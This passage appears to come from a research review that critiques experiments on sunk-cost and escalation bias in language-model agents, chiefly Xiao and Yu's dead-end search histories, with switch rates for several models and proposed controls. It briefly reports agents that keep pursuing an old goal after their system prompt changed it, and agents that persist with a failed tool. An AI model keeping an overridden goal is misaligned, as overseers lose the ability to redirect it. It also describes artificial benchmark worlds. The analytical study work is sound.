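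In a further experiment, Llama 3.1 8B went bankrupt in 2% of games with a compulsory stake of $70, 5% when it chose a stake of up to $70 at the start and had to keep it, and 85% when it could choose a new stake every round. Lee and colleagues conclude that variable betting raises bankruptcy because it lets the model chase losses when it sets each new stake.

That is possible, but being able to change the bet also makes it easier to keep playing. A player who loses $70 and has $30 left can't bet $70 again, but can continue with smaller bets. The model usually stopped at its first loss when the bet was fixed, but played about 16 rounds when it could change the bet. Playing a losing game for longer makes bankruptcy more likely, whatever the reason for continuing.

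To isolate the effect of past losses, a researcher could compare a player who started with $100 and lost $40 with a player who started with $60. Both now have $60 to bet and face the same future odds. If the first player bets more or stops less often, the loss is the likely cause.

### Bidding more than a dollar for a dollar

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares language models' auction bids with economic theory and with human bids, but that comparison doesn't test the effect of past spending.

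The dollar auction looks better suited to this purpose. Bidders compete for a dollar, and the two highest bidders both pay their bids, but only the highest gets the dollar. People often end up bidding more than a dollar, and teachers use this as an example of escalation.

However, bidders can keep raising without any sunk-cost bias. Suppose a bidder has offered 95 cents and a rival has offered a dollar. Stopping loses 95 cents, while raising the bid to $1.05 and winning loses only 5 cents. If the rival raises again and the bidder stops, the loss is $1.05. Raising therefore risks an extra 10 cents for a chance to win a dollar, which is worthwhile if the rival has more than a 10% chance of dropping out.

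The same calculation applies if the bids are $4.95 and $5, because the earlier bid cancels out. A model that keeps raising may have misjudged its rival without giving any weight to what it has already bid. To test for the bias, a researcher would have to tell the model the rival's chance of dropping out, hold that chance at about 10%, and check whether the model raises more often at $4.95 than at 95 cents.

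## Search agents that inherit a failed line of work

In the fishing game, the models filled the nets themselves, so past effort and closeness to the goal grew together. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, instead supplied the past effort in the prompt. They had models answer questions by searching a small collection of documents, and in some runs the model's context already contained ten failed searches. They then recorded whether the model changed its approach. They present this as a test of the sunk-cost effect, but a model could continue with a failed approach for several other reasons.

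### The Norwick Trials question

A program wrote the documents, which describe invented people and organisations, so a model can't answer from memory. Each collection, or "world", has 19 to 29 documents of about 17 words each, and the sunk-cost test consists of 200 worlds. The model has one tool that searches the collection and returns up to three titles with snippets, and another that opens a document in full.

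In one world, the question is which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. Four documents lead to the answer:

1. The event record, which states that the curator came from the Halcyon Observatory delegation.
2. The delegation record, which names Dagny Hollman as the delegation's leader and the event's curator.
3. Hollman's biography, which mentions that she left in 1951 to start an organisation in Harrowgate.
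4. A founding record for Cobalt Laboratories, established in Harrowgate in 1951 with Hollman as founding director.

The answer is Cobalt Laboratories. A second chain of documents leads from the organising committee through a woman called Ilsa Kalvane to Meridian Analytics, but does not connect to the answer.

In the dead-end condition, the model's context begins with the question and ten tool calls along this second chain, written as if the model had made them. The first is a search for the organising committee, and the second is a search for Kalvane's biography. Every call comes with the results the search tool would really have returned. In the next message, the user tells the model to continue its investigation where it left off and answer the question.

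From there the model has 12 tool calls, counting both searches and document openings. The ten prefilled steps don't count toward the 12, so a model with the dead-end history has the same budget as one starting fresh, as a sunk-cost test requires. The budget is also generous, since a model that searched separately for each of the four documents and opened them all would use only eight calls.

### What counts as a switch

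Xiao and Yu count a strategy switch when, in at least one of the model's own searches, more than half of the documents returned come from the productive route (at least two on a page of three results). In runs without a history, the model has nothing to switch from, so a "switch" means only that it found the productive route.

A model that fails to switch may keep searching along the dead end, which is persistence, or it may stop searching and answer. The second is a real possibility because the dead-end history ends at an organisation and the question asks for one. A model that accepts Meridian Analytics as the answer has been misled, but it isn't persisting with the failed search.

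The measure also depends on which titles appear together in the search results. In the Norwick example, the first dead-end search returned three documents, two of them titled "Halcyon Observatory delegation to the Norwick Trials" and "the Norwick Trials". Judging by the titles, both belong to the productive route. If so, a model that repeated the dead-end search would be credited with a switch, while a model that opened those two documents directly from the history would get no credit until it searched again. The second model would probably have to search for Hollman to finish, so this may not affect many runs, but anyone with the search logs could check.

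### Separating length from content

Any long history might make a model search less well, whatever the history contains. Xiao and Yu therefore added a neutral history of ten searches for people and organisations unrelated to the question. It has the same structure as the dead-end history and is within 5% of its length. Let p₀ be the switch rate with no history, p_N the rate with the neutral history and p_D the rate with the dead-end history. Then

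p₀ − p_D = (p₀ − p_N) + (p_N − p_D)

The first bracket is the drop in switching caused by a long history of any kind, and the second is the further drop caused specifically by the dead end.

Qwen3-Next, a model from Alibaba, found the productive route in all 200 worlds without a history, in 174 (87%) after the neutral history, and in 47 (23.5%) after the dead-end history. Of the total loss of 76.5 percentage points, 13 came from having a long history and 63.5 from the dead end. Without the neutral control, Xiao and Yu would have overstated the dead-end effect by about a fifth.

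The two histories still differ in more than their direction. The neutral searches look irrelevant, so a model has an obvious reason to start again, while the dead-end searches look like partial progress. The second bracket therefore includes every difference between a plausible wrong lead and an irrelevant one.

### Results for nine models

The table gives the switch rates after each history and the dead-end effect, which is the difference between them. Every model switched in every world when it had no history.

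| Model | After neutral history | After dead end | Dead-end effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 | −1.9 to 1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% | 3.6 | 0.9 to 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% | 5.0 | 2.1 to 9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% | 6.7 | 3.3 to 11.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 7.5 | 4.0 to 12.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92.0% | 8.0 | 4.4 to 12.6 |
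| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85.0% | 15.0 | 10.3 to 20.6 |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% | 17.4 | 12.4 to 23.4 |
| Qwen3-Next | 87% | 23.5% | 63.5 | 55.3 to 70.1 |

Eight of the nine effects are statistically significant after correcting for the number of models, but the dead end made little difference for most models. GPT-5.6 Luna missed the productive route in only 7 of 197 worlds and Opus 5 in 30 of 200. Qwen3-Next is the only model that usually failed to find it.

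The 100% rates are a ceiling, which can hide an effect. MiniMax's tendency to look for the productive route may have weakened without changing the count. Harder worlds would make the test more sensitive to such a change.

All 200 worlds also come from one template, with a four-document route and a separate dead end, so the results may not apply to questions with a different structure.

### Larger and smaller models from the same developer

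The larger or newer models did no better in either of the two families with more than one model. Among Anthropic's models, the effect rises from 6.7 points for Haiku 4.5 to 15.0 points for Opus 5. Among OpenAI's, it is 3.6 points for Luna, the fast version of GPT-5.6, and 5.0 points for Sol, the more capable one.

The OpenAI difference could easily be due to chance. It is a difference of ten missed worlds versus seven, and combining the two intervals gives a range of −3 to +6 points. Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 are also too close together to rank.

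Opus 5 seems to differ from the rest of its family. Its interval overlaps slightly with the others, but that doesn't rule out a difference. Combining the intervals puts Opus 5 above Haiku 4.5 by 8.3 points (interval about 2 to 15) and above Sonnet 5 by 7.0 points (just over 0 to about 14). These figures are rough because they ignore that the models searched the same worlds, and because picking out the most extreme model after seeing the results makes a chance difference look more convincing than it is.

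Even if Opus 5 is more affected, this isn't evidence that capability causes the problem. The four Anthropic models come from different generations and differ in training as well as size. A more capable model may also follow instructions better, and the prompt tells it to continue from where it left off, so Opus 5 could lose points by doing as the user asked.

Other experiments on agents don't show capable models doing worse. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents a search tool that had stopped returning anything useful. Haiku 4.5 almost never gave up on it, while Sonnet 5 was the only agent that partly stopped in response to the evidence without prompting. In the fishing game, however, GPT-5 held on to its catch for longer than most people.

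Whether a model thinks before acting may matter more than its size. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models run a simulated stock portfolio under one goal, then changed the goal in the system prompt while leaving the model's earlier steps in its context. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the thinking version mostly adopted the new one. The result is rough, with only ten runs per experiment, but it compares versions of the same model with and without thinking, which Xiao and Yu didn't do.

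### Whose work it was

In a separate comparison, Xiao and Yu varied who had supposedly taken the ten dead-end steps, much as Staw varied who had made the first investment and Malberg's benchmark varied who had made the decision. They listed the steps in the user's message as one-line notes, introduced in one version as the model's own work so far and in the other as a previous assistant's notes. No model showed a detectable difference in switching between the two versions.

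Most of the models probably had no room to show an effect of ownership, so these results are weak evidence that ownership doesn't matter. For Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the reported difference is exactly zero, with an interval of −1.9 to +1.9 points. The formula Xiao and Yu use gives that interval when all 200 runs switch under each wording. The intervals for Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 are consistent with 200 switches under one wording and 199 under the other, and the interval for Haiku 4.5 is consistent with 200 and 197.

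If these reconstructions are right, the notes hardly hindered these models, whoever had written them. Opus 5 missed the productive route in 30 of 200 worlds after the dead-end tool calls, but apparently in none after a summary of the same steps. Comparing own and inherited work can't reveal much in a format where the work has no effect. Xiao and Yu conclude that for eight of the ten models in this comparison the two wordings are equivalent to within 5 points, which is correct for these prompts. Ownership might still matter with a history that did hinder the model.

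Qwen3-Next's much wider interval suggests it had more room to show an effect. It switched 8.0 percentage points less often when the notes came from someone else, with an interval of −15.6 to −0.3. This may be chance, since a test on the same pairs gives p = .056 before any correction for testing ten models. If the difference is real, it is the opposite of what escalation of commitment would predict.

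Both sets of notes also appear in the user's message, and a model may respond differently to text in its own turn. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is one minus the ratio of the second success rate to the first. It averaged 64.5% across 14 models that don't use reasoning. A model would have a blind spot of that size if it recovered from 80% of the mistakes in a user's message and 28.4% of the same mistakes in its own reply. Tsui notes that the design changes the position of the mistake as well as its apparent author, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of ownership.

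Telling a model that an earlier answer came from another model can also affect how readily it revises that answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave them advice and a chance to revise. Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the prompt hid its first answer, but only 13.1% when the answer was visible. This difference disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. However, a stated answer is a clearer commitment than a list of searches.

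A better version of Xiao and Yu's comparison would use the tool-call format, where the dead end does have an effect. In one arm, the calls would appear in the model's own turns. In a second, the user's message would contain the full text of the same calls and results, attributed to another assistant. A third arm would keep that text in the user's message but attribute it to the model, to separate the effect of where the text appears from the effect of whose work it is said to be.

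### Sunk cost, escalation or the pull of the context

The result is not evidence of escalation under the definition that requires responsibility. The models didn't choose the dead end, and telling them that the work was theirs made no detectable difference. The history also never states that the line of search has failed. The model has to infer this from ten unhelpful result pages, whereas the losses in Staw's task are explicit.

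A sunk-cost effect is harder to rule out, because models switch less after spending effort on the dead end than after spending equal effort elsewhere. But the dead-end history contains both the effort on one path and the names along that path, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Xiao and Yu also tried dead-end histories of two and five steps. If invested effort were the cause, two searches should matter much less than ten. But Qwen3-Next already switched far less after two steps, and the other models showed small declines or none as the history grew. Two searches take little effort, but they already put Ilsa Kalvane's name in the context, which may explain the effect.

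Models also continue patterns that aren't investments. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and rewrote the earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. Like the neutral history, this separates the length of a history from its content. With an error-free history, the largest models were almost perfect at turn 100, so length alone did little harm. They made more errors as the share of errors in the history rose, even though each step needed only one lookup and one addition to the stated total. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were unaffected.

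The same thing can happen with searches and other tool calls. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines small models that repeat a call they have just seen fail. According to the paper, recording the failure puts the text of the failed call in the context, where the model can easily copy it. Deleting the record doesn't help, because a model with no randomness in its output will make the same call again given the same context. To prevent the repeat, the context has to change without including the failed call.

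Menon and colleagues found a similar pull in histories that a model had actually produced. GPT-4o-mini managed a stock portfolio for 30 steps and drifted from its goal of maximising profit before a newer model took over. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had resisted drift when they ran the portfolio from the start, but they generally continued GPT-4o-mini's drift after taking over. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In a longer version, several models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited. This looks like attachment to past investments, but overlooking the option to sell would produce the same behaviour.

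A general tendency to follow the context can't be the whole explanation either, because Xiao and Yu's other tests rank the models differently. MiniMax M2.5 always escaped the dead end, yet it was 66 points more likely to adopt a wrong answer when the document supporting that answer came first in the results, the largest such effect of any model. The two GPT-5.6 models barely reacted to the dead end but lost more than 40 points of accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer. The dead end lowered Opus 5's switching rate by 15 points, but the user's suggestion didn't lower its accuracy.

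The simplest explanation for part of the effect is that the model is following its instruction. After a dead-end history, "Continue your investigation from where you left off" directs the model further along Kalvane's chain, whereas after a neutral history the same words give it hardly any direction. Replacing the instruction with a plain request to answer the question would show how much of the effect remains.

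To test for a sunk-cost effect in particular, the experimenter could keep the history the same and change only the stated total cost of the ten searches, from one dollar in one version to a thousand dollars in the other. Further searches would be free in both. Copying, length and misleading names would then be the same, so any difference in switching would be due to the amount already spent.

### When the models do the searching themselves

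In an exploratory arm, Xiao and Yu had the model generate its own history instead of giving it a fabricated one. They rigged the search tool to favour dead-end documents for the model's first five searches, then let the tool work normally. The 12-call limit included those five searches, and a switch could count only from the sixth search on.

| Model | Runs that reached a sixth search | Switched, of those | Switched, of all runs |
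|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 12.5% | 96.0% | 12.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.5% | 79.1% | 17.0% |
| GLM-5 | 24.4% | 79.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.8% | 48.7% | 18.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49.5% | 80.6% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 58.5% | 81.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.5% | 85.5% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.5% | 77.6% | 48.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 83.0% | 99.4% | 82.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.5% | 85.4% | 85.0% |

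The last column includes both runs in which the model persisted with the dead end and runs that ended without a switch because the model never got a fair chance to leave it. Some runs used up the budget first. A model that opens two documents after every search uses three calls per search, so its 12 calls run out after four searches. Other models may have given up or settled on an answer.

Among runs that reached a sixth search, most models switched about 80% of the time or more. Haiku 4.5 is the exception at 49%, and Qwen3-Next's 96% comes from only 25 runs. These runs are also a selected group, since a model that keeps searching after five poor result pages may already doubt its direction. The arm has no neutral version in which the first five searches return irrelevant documents, so it can't show that working along the dead end reduced switching.

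Qwen3-Next's 63.5-point effect in the main experiment could come mostly from a tendency to stop too early rather than to persist too long. When it did its own searching, it stopped after five or fewer searches in 175 of 200 runs. In the main experiment, it may have read the prefilled history, taken Meridian Analytics or another name from it, and answered. Counting the live searches in the runs without a switch would show whether it did.

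Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence about what agents do after their own failures. Their agents had up to eight actions to answer each question, and in some runs every search returned an unrelated paragraph. The agents judged 97 to 100% of these results useless when asked in a separate copy of the conversation, so they recognised the failure. Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless on 284 questions, and afterwards answered only one of those questions without being forced to. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

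This persistence with a failing source may not be caused by past effort. The basic prompt left out the limit on actions and the rule that an unanswered question would count as wrong, so the model had no stated reason to stop. When Zhang and colleagues added both facts, the smaller models answered at the limit, and when the limit was doubled, they answered at the new one. The main comparison also holds the number of past searches constant, so it tests the models' response to evidence rather than to past effort.

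The researchers also gave agents a second search tool that still worked. Two Qwen3 models switched to it after the first useless result. By the fourth action, Llama 3.1 8B had switched on only 17% of questions and Qwen2.5 7B on 49%. None of the agents became clearly more likely to switch as failures accumulated, until the researchers disabled the failing tool after five useless results.

### Fabricated histories and the missing model

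Prefilling lets Xiao and Yu give every model the same ten steps, which they couldn't do if each model did its own searching. However, the steps may differ from what the models would do on their own. Without a history, every model found the productive route in every world, so none would be likely to make ten searches in a row along the dead end. In the Norwick example, the visible part of the history contains only searches, although the system prompt includes instructions to read documents and think step by step.

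A model that detects the fabrication might treat the record as unreliable and start again, which would make the effect look smaller. It might instead take the record as a sign of what the user wants and carry on. Using real failed runs from a weaker model, as Menon and colleagues did, would avoid artificial-looking steps, though the steps would still not be the tested model's own.

Claude Fable 5 is missing from the main comparison for a related reason. Its safety layer blocks fabricated tool histories, so Xiao and Yu couldn't run the dead-end or neutral conditions on it. They did test it in the comparison of own and inherited notes, where the difference was 1.0 point (−1.7 to 4.0), and in the arm with rigged searches. Neither result can substitute for the missing conditions, because the notes seem to have had little effect on any Claude model and the rigged arm has no control. The main comparison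 therefore covers four of the five Anthropic models they tested, and Fable 5 could have continued the rise from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 5 or reversed it.

### Whether less switching meant fewer right answers

Xiao and Yu report final accuracy in their tests of misleading suggestions but only switching for the dead-end histories, so it is unknown how many of the 30 worlds where Opus 5 didn't switch ended in a wrong answer.

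There is good reason to expect some loss of accuracy, because a model that never sees a productive document can only guess. To check the worlds, Xiao and Yu gave Sonnet 4.6 only the dead-end documents, and it never answered correctly. With the productive documents, it answered correctly in all 200 worlds.

But the switch rate doesn't directly measure accuracy. If every run with a switch ended correctly and every run without one ended wrongly, the dead end would lower Opus 5's accuracy by 15 points and Qwen3-Next's by 63.5. The actual loss could be smaller, because a model can collect the productive documents one at a time without any page containing a majority of them. It could also be larger, because a model that switches on its eleventh call may not have time to finish.

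Xiao and Yu's other tests show that search behaviour and accuracy can diverge widely. When a user suggested a wrong answer, GLM-5 was just as likely to find the documents that contradicted it, but its accuracy fell by 21 points. When told to look for contrary evidence, MiniMax M2.5 opened such documents 7 points more often but answered correctly 10.5 points less often.

Research on longer web searches also leaves it unclear how much a wrong direction harms an agent's final answer. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) attributes about 78% of failures on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, to agents that never established a reliable direction. *SearchAuditor* (2026) finds that agents rarely stop after going wrong, but that only 22.8% of failures occur because the agent never retrieved the decisive evidence. These results don't contradict each other, because the two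 studies use different tasks and categories. An agent can do most of its searching in the wrong place, still come across the right document, and then fail to use it. In Xiao and Yu's worlds, grading the final answers after the neutral and dead-end histories would measure the harm directly.
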